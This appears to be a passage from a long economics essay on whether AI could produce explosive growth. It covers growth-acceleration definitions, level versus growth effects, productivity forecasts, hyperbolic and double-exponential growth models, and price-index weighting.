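The largest of the 83 accelerations, Haiti's, is also the least trustworthy. In the Penn World Table, the dataset behind the main results, Haiti's growth rises from −2.3 percent a year before 1990 to 12.7 percent after it. In the World Bank's data, Haiti's output per person shrinks by 5 percent a year over that later period. The two sources broadly agree on about four fifths of the episodes that both cover, but selecting for extreme growth also tends to select extreme errors.

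A later critique concerns the use of averages. Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues, in *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations*, applied the same conditions to data running to 2023 and found accelerations in Zimbabwe starting in 1968 and 2008. In both cases one or two strong years after a deep downturn had lifted the eight-year average. India, which grew quickly and steadily for decades, had no acceleration at all, because its growth never rose by 2 points for eight years. (The 2004 paper did list one for India, starting in 1982, so the data matter here too.)

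Their replacement sets a separate threshold for each country, based equally on the average and the volatility of its growth. Growth must stay above the threshold for at least eight years, with some allowance for a temporary dip, and output at the end must at least match its highest level before the episode. By this definition, there were 134 accelerations, lasting 13.4 years on average. The method suits comparisons between countries but would be a poor model for a world threshold, because a more volatile past would raise the growth rate required to count as explosive.

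### Adapting the filter to explosive growth

Raising the growth threshold from 3.5 percent to 20 or 30 percent is simple, and it makes the 2-point acceleration condition almost redundant, since going from 3 percent to 20 percent is a rise of 17 points. Deciding how long the growth must last is harder, because eight years at 3.5 percent add 32 percent to output, about as much as one year at 30 percent. If the eight-year window is meant to ensure that a meaningful amount of growth has taken place, one explosive year is enough. But the window also excludes temporary distortions, such as a new oil field or a change in company accounts, which can affect a single year's figures however fast the economy normally grows.

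Three years would be a plausible compromise. Three years of 30 percent growth multiply output by 2.2, so a filter could require GWP to reach 2.2 times its earlier peak within three years. Measuring from the peak is stricter than the third condition of Hausmann and colleagues, which requires only that output regain its old high and counts growth during the recovery towards the average. A minimum for each year, perhaps 15 percent, would exclude periods in which one enormous year made up for two ordinary ones.

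Guyana's boom from 2022 to 2024 meets all of these conditions, which suggests that no rule about time alone can separate a resource boom from a general acceleration. The 2004 filter avoids this problem by excluding countries with fewer than a million people, and a filter for explosive growth avoids it by using world output. The data source for such a filter would also have to be specified in advance, because figures for Haiti and Guyana differ so much between publishers.

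Any minimum duration delays the answer. Under the eight-year rule, the latest starting date the economists could test in their 2004 paper was 1992. A three-year minimum would shorten the delay, but if growth were explosive, the world economy would already have more than doubled by then.

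## Does AI raise the level of output or its growth rate?

Economists distinguish between a level effect, which permanently raises output but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, and a growth effect, which permanently raises the growth rate itself. Either could produce a year of growth above 30 percent, but with a level effect, growth would eventually return to its previous long-run rate.

Lucas (1988), in *On the mechanics of economic development*, treats the distinction as fundamental to thinking about policy, and observes that even sophisticated discussions of growth often blur it. It is easiest to see on a graph of the logarithm of output against time, where steady growth is a straight line:

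ln Y_t = ln Y_0 + t × ln(1+g)

On a log-scale plot of output over time, a level effect shifts the line up and keeps it parallel to the old one. A growth effect makes the line steeper, so the gap between the new path and the old one keeps widening. A permanent growth effect always overtakes a one-off level effect eventually, but that can take a long time. If output normally grows by 3 percent a year, a permanent rise in growth to 4 percent takes 42 years to overtake a one-off gain of 50 percent. Level effects can also be enormous. A tenfold gain in output equals 78 years of growth at 3 percent.

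### What produces each effect

In growth models, whether AI raises the level of output or its growth rate depends mainly on whether an essential input stays scarce. The standard starting point is the model Robert Solow published in 1956. It uses the production function Y = A K^a L^(1−a), assumes that people save a fixed share of output, and takes the growth of technology and of the workforce as given. If AI raises productivity once, by 10 percent, output immediately rises by 10 percent. Because their income is higher, people then save and invest more, and with a capital exponent of 0.3, output ends up 14.6 percent above its old path. The extra growth then stops because returns to capital diminish.

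A higher saving rate also has only a level effect in this model, which surprised economists at the time. Doubling the saving rate eventually makes output about 35 percent higher than it would otherwise be. Half of this adjustment takes about eleven years in the version Lucas fitted to American data, so growth can stay above its long-run rate for decades after a single increase in saving.

More research has a similar result in the model set out by Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Here A is the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers, and ideas grow at the rate

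R^λ × A^(−β)

The positive number β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ captures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If a larger share of the population goes into research, the stock of ideas grows faster at first. But as the stock grows, each further percentage gain gets harder, and the growth rate falls back. In the long run, the growth rate of output per person is proportional to the growth rate of the population, whatever share of people do research.

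*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, uses a version of this model with specific numerical values. With these values, permanently doubling research effort relative to its old path doubles the growth rate of ideas at first. The stock of ideas eventually becomes about 27 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and half of that gain takes around eleven years. AI could raise the long-run growth rate in this model if it supplied researchers whose numbers grew faster than the human population. With enough automation, the growth rate could keep rising, and World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks if automation is equal across sectors.

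The clearest growth effect comes from an economy whose only input is capital that it can produce itself. If output is Y = BK, where B is output per unit of capital, and people invest a share s of output, then

growth rate = sB − δ

where δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Doubling the amount of capital now doubles output, so returns never diminish. The survey *Lecture Notes on Economic Growth(I)* gives this as the general condition for growth that sustains itself: returns must be constant in the inputs that people can accumulate. A one-off rise in productivity, which was a level effect in Solow's model, permanently raises growth in this one.

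But being able to reproduce every input doesn't guarantee fast growth. Korinek and colleagues use a capital stock worth 3.5 years of output and depreciation of 5 percent a year. If the same ratio held in an economy where capital was the only input, a saving rate of 20 percent would give growth of just 0.7 percent. Growth of 30 percent at that saving rate would need each dollar of capital to yield $1.75 of output a year, about six times as much as now. Erdil and Besiroglu reach 30 percent with the same saving rate because the AI workers in their model, at $15,000 each, make capital far more productive than it is today.

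AI that helps people do their jobs is therefore likely to raise the level of output, while AI that replaces workers and that firms can build in any quantity could raise its growth rate. If energy, land or some human task stayed scarce, returns would diminish again. Output would still rise by a large amount over a long period, but its growth rate would not stay higher permanently.

### When a level effect looks explosive

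The growth rate during a level effect depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A 50 percent gain adds about 4 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread over ten years, and 50 points if it arrives in one. A tenfold gain over five years means growth of 58 percent a year, not counting growth that would have happened anyway. The table adds ordinary growth of 3 percent to each gain.

| Gain in the level of output | Growth if it takes 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
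|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 13 percent | 5.0 percent | 4.0 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 55 percent | 12 percent | 7.3 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Tenfold | 930 percent | 63 percent | 29.7 percent | 16 percent |
| Hundredfold | 10,200 percent | 159 percent | 63 percent | 29.7 percent |

A tenfold gain in output has to occur within about ten years for growth to average 30 percent a year, and a hundredfold gain within about twenty. A large enough level effect can still satisfy a rule that requires fast growth to last a decade.

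New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so growth in the fastest year is well above the average. Suppose a tenfold gain in output follows this pattern, with the middle 80 percent of the rise (measured in logarithms) taking ten years. Growth averages 24 percent over those ten years but reaches 32 percent in the fastest one. The single-year definition would count this as explosive growth, although the economy would later return to 3 percent growth.

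### Rapid automation as a temporary surge

Erdil and Besiroglu use this possibility as a fallback argument for explosive growth, in case AI has no lasting growth effect. In their model, output depends on a large number of tasks that are complements, so doing much more of one task cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. AI automates all but a fraction f of the tasks and performs them in unlimited amounts, while people move to the tasks that remain. Output is then multiplied by

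f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number, and a more negative ρ means more severe bottlenecks. If a tenth of tasks remain (f = 0.1) and ρ = −1, output rises a hundredfold.

With ρ = −1, each task holds output back by an amount equal to one divided by the work that goes into it. Automation removes nine tenths of this drag. Everyone then moves to the remaining tasks, which each receive ten times as much work, so their drag falls to a tenth of its previous level. Total drag therefore falls to a hundredth of its old value. Estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour in the United States imply values of ρ between −1.2 and −0.14, and Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that ρ would have to be below about −2 to block massive gains.

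In their formula, the share of tasks that AI cannot do matters more than the severity of the bottlenecks, ρ. If a tenth of tasks remain, output rises 32-fold at ρ = −2, and at least tenfold however severe the bottlenecks are. If half remain, output rises only fourfold even with the milder bottlenecks of ρ = −1. Even these figures assume that displaced workers can do any of the remaining jobs, such as nursing or plumbing, as well as the people already in them.

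Erdil and Besiroglu also acknowledge that they have no good estimate of f and that real AI systems would not supply unlimited work. If AI put only ten times as much work as before into each automated task, the hundredfold gain in the example would shrink to tenfold. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, too few to increase the amount of work. The gain could also arrive slowly. A hundredfold rise spread over fifty years would give growth of about 13 percent a year, extraordinary but well short of explosive. They consider this argument weaker than the ones in which AI makes labour reproducible, and I think they are right, because whether growth becomes explosive depends on timing that the model leaves out.

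### Forecasts that give a level

Many forecasts of AI's economic effect are gains in the level of output, which must be spread over time to be compared with a growth rate. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* cites Goldman Sachs's early prediction that AI would raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. That comes to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu answered such predictions with a much lower one. He uses Hulten's theorem, by which a small cost saving on one task raises total productivity by the saving times the task's share of the economy. He estimates that AI can affect 20 percent of the economy's tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use on 23 percent of those. On these tasks, he estimates that AI saves 27 percent of labour costs and that labour makes up 53.5 percent of the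 total cost. Multiplying the four numbers gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports the corresponding gain in GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

Other economists have used nearly the same formula with different numbers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (2026) compares three of these studies. Korinek and colleagues' cost savings are in logarithms, so a value of 0.80 means that productivity on a task more than doubles.

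| Forecast | Share of tasks affected | Share of those done with AI | Cost saving | Labour share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
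| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, added a timetable for adoption. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, counts 40 percent of labour income as exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share, mainly because he includes tasks that AI could do 50 to 90 percent of. Like Acemoglu, he assumes that firms will automate 23 percent of exposed work, but he expects savings on labour costs to rise from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. He projects that AI's contribution to productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade. In his projection, AI raises productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075, which is less than two years of growth at 2 percent.

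Arnon's forecast also contains a very small growth effect. The industries that use AI most already have faster productivity growth, and their rising share of the economy permanently adds slightly under 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. This accounts for most of the gain after 2055.

Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. By the start of 2030, US GDP is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and has grown 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent over the preceding year. In the extreme scenario, growth averages about 10 percent a year from mid-2026 and is still rising when the scenario ends. Very little of this growth comes from faster research, which makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. The number of tasks AI can do and its use on them both follow S-curves that level off, which means much of the surge in growth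 would eventually fade, but Korinek and colleagues don't say when.

Critics have questioned both the inputs and the scope of Acemoglu's estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* examines why it is so far below the forecasts of other academic economists. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast his estimated gain of under 2 percent over ten years with claims that world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. Because Acemoglu's gain is spread over a decade, it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

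The scope of these estimates matters more for the question of explosive growth. A calculation based on cost savings for a fixed list of tasks can only show AI raising the level of output, because the savings stop growing once everyone has adopted the technology. Acemoglu's result depends on AI working through such savings, and Arnon leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. Their low figures are evidence that adoption will be slow and narrow, though some of the inputs come from experiments with tools as old as ChatGPT-3.5. The method excludes a growth effect from the start, so the figures are not evidence against one.

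### Does it help to forecast the level first?

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend thinking in levels even when the question is about growth. They suggest first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the annual growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and at that rate people would be a hundred times as rich after 30 years. They bet that most people would arrive at much lower growth rates this way than if asked for a rate directly.

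A growth rate can be converted into a level of output without changing the forecast, but if Moll and Imas are right about how people answer, asking for one rather than the other changes what they predict. Someone who predicts 15 percent annual growth and also thinks that output will double in 15 years is being inconsistent, since 15 percent growth would multiply output by about eight in that time. The arithmetic doesn't show which belief to give up. Moll and Imas favour the lower forecast, but they report no experiment on which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts.

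Asking forecasters about levels may push their answers too low. People tend to underestimate compound growth, so a correct figure for the distant future often sounds absurd. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year after 1979 and nearly quadrupled in the first 15 years. A forecaster in 1979 who dismissed a fourfold rise as implausible would have ruled out roughly what happened. But forecasters can easily state a growth rate without considering what it implies, and asking about the level is a good way to catch that mistake.

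Converting the level into one constant growth rate creates another bias. As Moll and Imas point out, if growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later to reach the same level. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for ten years. For people to be twice as rich after 15 years, growth would then have to be 10.4 percent a year for the last five years, and for them to be ten times as rich, it would have to be 52 percent. In the tenfold case, growth would average only 16.6 percent over the 15 years, even though the last five were explosive. Anyone using the levels-first method to judge whether growth will pass 30 percent in a single year therefore has to forecast the level at several dates along the way, not just at the end.

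Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save, instead of asking about levels or growth rates of output. Putting the median answers into the model gave a path close to the substantial scenario. Respondents didn't have to compound growth rates, but the result depends on the model, including its assumption that AI will not affect physical work before 2030.

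### Why the data cannot tell them apart in time

While output is rising, a level effect and a growth effect can produce the same figures, so no statistical test on those figures could distinguish them. If one economy grows by 30 percent a year for five years and then returns to 3 percent, and another keeps growing by 30 percent, both will be 3.7 times their original size after five years. Even when growth slows, it takes more time to learn whether the surge has ended or a recession has interrupted it.

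Small effects are also hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose productivity growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Detecting Arnon's lasting gain of 0.04 points with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 2,500 years of data. Growth of 30 percent would stand out in its first year, but that year's figures would not show whether it would last.

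US history shows how long it can be hard to tell level effects from growth effects. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, finds that a constant growth trend fits US output per person since the late nineteenth century reasonably well. Yet over that period Americans spent more time in education and devoted more effort to research, which should have raised growth temporarily and the level of output permanently. Jones (2021) attributes more than 80 percent of US growth since 1950 to rising education, a better allocation of talent and resources, and more intensive research worldwide. Population growth, the only long-run source of growth in the model, accounts for about 20 percent. The steady trend may therefore be mostly a series of level effects, and growth could slow markedly once they run out.

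Current figures are even less informative about AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the rise in share prices included. This is extra demand, which could disappear if the boom ended. Furman sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues all start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Weak effects so far therefore fit both the modest scenario and the beginning of the extreme one.

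Evidence about inputs can help distinguish a growth effect from a level effect before output figures can. A growth effect becomes more plausible if firms can keep adding AI workers without being limited by scarce energy or by tasks that only people can do, and a level effect if growth slows as adoption nears its ceiling. Adoption still looks far from that ceiling. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the work people do and was in use on a tenth of that 14 percent. Several years of accelerating growth would therefore be consistent with either effect.

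## What mathematical shapes can accelerating growth take?

Growth can jump to a higher rate and stay there, as in an economy whose only input is capital it produces itself. Output then still grows exponentially. If the growth rate rises by a steady percentage every year, output follows a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential. Output that follows a hyperbola grows even faster in the long run and reaches infinity at a finite date. The shape alone doesn't determine how soon growth passes 30 percent.

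### The growth equation

Most discussions start from one equation:

dY/dt = kY^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which output Y is rising, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly that speed responds to the level of output. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate:

g = kY^(r−1)

If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as output rises. With r = 0, output gains the same amount every year, and a growth rate that starts at 3 percent halves in about 33 years. With r = 0.5, it halves in about 67 years. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant at k, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with output, so each doubling of output takes less time than the one before.

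The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, shows where this leads. Differentiating the formula for g gives dg/dt = (r−1)g², which means that 1/g falls by r−1 every year. It starts at 1/g0, where g0 is the initial growth rate, and reaches zero after

T = 1/((r−1)g0)

years. At that point the growth rate and output are both infinite. Until then, output follows a hyperbola:

Y = Y0 × (1 − t/T)^(−1/(r−1))

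Suppose r = 2 and growth starts at 3 percent. Then 1/g starts at 33.3 and falls by 1 each year. By year 30 it has fallen to 3.3, growth is 30 percent, and output is ten times its starting level. Output in the model becomes infinite in year 33.3. (These are instantaneous rates, but here they equal growth over the previous year, so output in year 30 is exactly 30 percent higher than in year 29.) The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3, the third 4.2 and the fourth 2.1. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 33.3 years.

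With r = 1.5, the growth rate rises only with the square root of output. It reaches 30 percent in year 60, when output has risen a hundredfold, and the model's output becomes infinite in year 66.7.

Because r−1 is in the denominator, the date is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. With r = 1.1, the same economy diverges after 333 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines this sensitivity in forecasts for AI software that improves itself. It uses an illustrative range of estimates for the strength of the feedback and keeps only the cases in which the model diverges. The median wait until divergence is 17 months, but the wait has a 7 percent chance of exceeding ten years. The average wait is infinite because some cases lie arbitrarily close to the borderline between diverging and not diverging.

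In growth models, r rises above 1 when output feeds back into all of its own inputs and those inputs together have increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model in which AI workers are part of the capital stock and investment also pays for research. If doubling that capital doubles output, any additional gain from research makes returns increasing. Ideas get harder to find, but estimates for the US economy imply that research contributes enough to make growth hyperbolic if the exponent on capital exceeds 0.68.

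A hyperbolic explosion can build slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes a simulation in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, reaches 6.1 percent by 2030 and 9.6 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures are close to the simple hyperbolic equation, in which the reciprocal of the growth rate falls to zero in a straight line. The reciprocal is 16.4 in 2030 and 10.4 in 2040, and a line through those two points reaches zero in 2057.

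### Double exponentials

In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The rate eventually exceeds any given level, but output is finite at every date. No value of r in the growth equation produces this shape, because r = 1 gives a constant growth rate and any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth.

The table compares paths that all start with 3 percent growth. "Rising by 10 percent a year" means that the growth rate itself rises by 10 percent each year, going from 3 percent to about 3.3 percent in the first year.

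| Path | Growth in year 20 | Year in which growth reaches 30 percent | Output by then, as a multiple of the start | Year in which output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (r = 1) | 3.0 percent | Never | – | Never |
| Growth rate rising by 3 percent a year | 5.5 percent | 77 | 8,100 | Never |
| Growth rate rising by 10 percent a year | 22 percent | 23 | 15 | Never |
| Hyperbola, r = 1.1 | 3.2 percent | 300 | 10 billion | 333 |
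| Hyperbola, r = 1.5 | 4.3 percent | 60 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Hyperbola, r = 2 | 7.5 percent | 30 | 10 | 33.3 |

Every hyperbola eventually overtakes every double exponential. But the faster double exponential in the table reaches 30 percent growth seven years before the hyperbola with r = 2, and the hyperbola with r = 1.1 stays below 30 percent for three centuries.

### Type I and Type II explosions

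Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, define two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at any point in time. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. They note that writers who give a date for the "singularity" differ on which type they mean. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who gives a date around 2045, seems to expect Type I, while the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge seems to have predicted Type II. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same two categories and add two milder possibilities, a permanently higher growth rate and a lower one.

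A Type I explosion can result from automating the production of all goods. Output is then Y = BK, as in the previous section, but now technical progress keeps raising B. If B improves at rate b, and s and δ are again the investment and depreciation rates, then

growth rate = b + sB − δ

Since B grows exponentially, so does the middle term. The process can be very slow. In the earlier example, an economy saves 20 percent of its output and grows by 0.7 percent a year. If B rises by 1 percent a year, growth starts at 1.7 percent and takes about 180 years to reach 30 percent. If B rises by 3 percent a year, growth starts at 3.7 percent and reaches 30 percent in 57 years.

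Automating research as well can produce a Type II explosion. In the version that Aghion and colleagues analyse, capital does all the research, and the stock of ideas A grows according to

dA/dt = K × A^φ

where φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Capital grows with output, and output grows with ideas, so the system behaves much like a single equation, dA/dt = A^(1+φ). This is the growth equation with r = 1+φ, and it diverges at 1/(φ × A0^φ), which is the earlier formula for T in different notation. The explosion is stronger than in the first case because the whole economy can use an idea at once. Doubling both capital and ideas therefore more than doubles output.

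Partial automation can be enough for a singularity if doing more of one task can sufficiently make up for doing less of another. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, capital does half the tasks in production and half of those in research, and φ is 0.5. Output then diverges if it rises by more than half a percent for each 1 percent increase in ideas. The published proof of the general result contained an error. On a corrected copy, Jones credits Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a valid proof, and links to another proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. If the tasks are complements, as in models where "weak links" hold growth back, a singularity requires automating all of them.

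If new ideas become so hard to find that φ is zero or negative, the single equation no longer gives accelerating growth, even with research fully automated. Aghion and colleagues compare the search for ideas to fishing. AI might fish much better than people do, but "it would not change what is in the pond". They think much of the evidence on innovation is consistent with low values of φ. One exception is the growing burden of learning what others have discovered, which might slow an AI system much less than it slows a human researcher.

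### Ord's tests for a singularity

Under the growth equation, all super-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time, because the growth rate can depend only on a power of output. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) removes that restriction. He models AI systems that help to build better AI systems, so A now stands for AI capability. It improves at a speed f(A), where f can be any positive function.

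A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the time for all the gains from the starting level A0 to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

Capability reaches infinity at a finite time t* if and only if this integral is finite. For f(A) = kA^r with r above 1, the integral is again 1/((r−1)g0). Growth is super-exponential under the weaker condition that f(A)/A rises without limit.

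The function f(A) = A log A meets the weaker condition but fails the integral test. The growth rate of A is log A, which rises without limit, but so does the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A). A therefore never reaches infinity in finite time. Capability follows a double exponential, A0^(e^t), for any starting level A0 above 1. Going from 10 to 10^100 takes 4.6 units of time, and each squaring of A takes 0.69 units. Multiplying f by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which still has no singularity, but f(A) = A(log A)² does produce one.

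Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another. This case is narrow, and a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would rule it out. The case becomes far more important once the model accounts for the time that improvement takes.

An AI system has to design, train and deploy its successor before the successor can contribute anything. If each cycle takes a fixed time, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to capability, so there can be no singularity, however large the gains. For example, if capability A grows continuously at a rate of A², it follows a hyperbola, but if A² is added once per cycle, growth is only double exponential.

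Ord then lets the length of the cycles vary. Let T_n be the duration of the nth cycle and ΔA_n the gain in capability from it. The resulting theorem states that capability has a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- the sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite
- the sum ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time. Cycle times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the sum is infinite and there is no singularity, even if every cycle multiplies capability by 2^A. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many cycles finish within about 101 years, and a singularity follows even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to capability.

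The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers and double computing speed in two years, they can achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. On paper, their speed becomes infinite after four years because each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Li and colleagues prove a related result for continuous growth. In their model, any fixed delay before better AI contributes to research removes the singularity, though growth is still faster than exponential. With a three-month delay and their illustrative estimate of the feedback, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months.

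Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times could approach zero. Developing new chip-making equipment takes decades, and improving a model's initial training takes months. Some changes to the software around a model take only seconds, but these alone would soon run out of room for improvement. Ord finds it plausible that capability would grow super-exponentially while automation shortens the cycles, then grow at a fast but constant rate once the cycles can get no shorter, and finally level off.

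### From AI capability to output

The integral test and the theorem about cycles are mathematical results, so they apply to output as well as to AI capability. Singular growth is even less likely for output, because expanding it also requires building factories, power stations and mines. If these take at least some minimum time to build, there can be no singularity that depends on what they produce.

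But removing the singularity does little to delay explosive growth. If output feeds back into growth only once a year in the example with r = 2 and 3 percent initial growth, the first year with growth above 30 percent comes three years later than in the continuous model. Output is about 12 times its starting level in year 33, just before the continuous model diverges, and more than a million times its starting level in year 40, which is no more plausible than infinite output.

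Ord's results concern capability, not output, which also depends on things that AI may be unable to speed up. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI system that improves its own intelligence until that intelligence is infinite. If production also needs physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest, and output diverges only if the AI finds ways to improve physical work just as dramatically. In Jones and Tonetti's model, GDP would rise by less than a fifth if productivity became infinite in all the cognitive work that people now do, which makes up about a third of the economy by cost.

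AI capability is also harder to put on a scale than output. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI progress is super-exponential can therefore depend on the scale used. Real output has a conventional scale, which makes its percentage growth meaningful, though the growth rate still depends on which prices are used to calculate it.

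Unlike real output, some measures of capability could reach infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, that time is infinite, which only means that its success rate has reached 100 percent.

### What a singularity means

Hyperbolic models came into use to fit long-run historical growth, and the best-known date predicted by one of them has just passed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The curve reached infinity in late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. The paper gave the date as Friday 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The population biologist Joel Cohen called this a joke, according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). World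 population is about 8.3 billion, according to *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (TechSpot, 2026).

The formula fit well, with a typical error of 7 percent over nearly two thousand years. It corresponds to r of about 2. For the year 2000, it gives 6.9 billion people, about an eighth too many, and population growth of 3.7 percent, compared with an actual rate of about 1.3 percent. The population estimate was still roughly right, but the growth rate was far too high because people had begun to have fewer children, which the model could not represent.

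The date of a singularity is an upper limit on how long the model can hold, because something outside the model must have taken over by then. Von Foerster did not believe that the population would become infinite, as Time magazine reported in 1960, and Ord doubts that anyone who studies intelligence explosions expects infinite capability. The model can still be useful before the singularity. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until they run short of food, and a hyperbola could likewise describe an economy well while output rises a hundredfold.

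### Shape and threshold

Under the 30 percent definition, an economy that grows by a constant 31 percent a year is growing explosively without accelerating. Growth theorists often use "explosive" differently. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two main simulations, growth gradually approaches 19 percent a year. They call this a very high rate but "not explosive", because it eventually settles down. By the same standard, constant growth of 40 percent wouldn't be explosive either, while a hyperbola with r = 1.1 would be, even during the centuries it spends below 30 percent. A theoretical result that AI leads to "explosive growth" may therefore imply nothing about whether growth will pass 30 percent this century.

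Hyperbolas also fit poorly with rules that require fast growth to last. With r = 2, an economy growing by 20 percent a year is five years from its singularity. Growth stays above 20 percent for ten years before the path diverges only if r is 1.5 or less, and above 30 percent for ten years only if r is about 1.33 or less. For higher values of r, whether explosive growth lasts a decade depends entirely on what happens after the model stops applying. Christiano's doubling rule is easier to apply. A hyperbola completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins if r is 3 or less, so most of the paths economists discuss would count as a slow takeoff.

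It would be very hard to tell from data which shape growth was following. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. This looks like the start of a hyperbola, but if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 points, the measure would never become infinite. The integral test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so no finite run of data can determine its result without an assumption about the form of f.

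Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation has the same problem. In its three versions, growth eventually becomes infinite, settles at 19 percent or falls to a low rate, but the paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Nobody could verify that growth met a definition requiring a singularity, whereas checking for growth of 30 percent takes only the latest year's output and the highest annual output before it.

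## How much does the growth figure depend on price weights?

Whether measured output has passed 130 percent of its earlier peak can depend on how much weight statisticians give each good in the output index. At ordinary growth rates, the choice of weights makes little difference. But if one good becomes ten times as plentiful in a year, the choice can change measured growth by tens of percentage points.

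### One year, four growth rates

Different goods have no common unit except money, so statisticians value them at a fixed set of prices and have to choose which set. *Estimating Methods*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, gives an example. Shoppers buy 10 apples at 20 cents each and 30 oranges at 10 cents each in the first year, then 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents in the second. Fruit output rises by 20 percent at first-year prices and by 6 percent at second-year prices.

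Let p and q be the price and quantity of each good, with 0 for the first year and 1 for the second. The three standard formulas are

Laspeyres = Σ p0 q1 / Σ p0 q0

Paasche = Σ p1 q1 / Σ p1 q0

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

BEA uses the Fisher index for real GDP, which gives 12.7 percent for the fruit.

A fourth method, the continuous index, weights each good's growth rate by its current share of spending and updates the shares at every moment:

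g = Σ σ_i g_i

Here σ_i is good i's share of spending and g_i is the growth rate of its quantity. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) points out that real data arrive only every quarter or year, so statisticians have to use the shares from the first period, the second or something in between.

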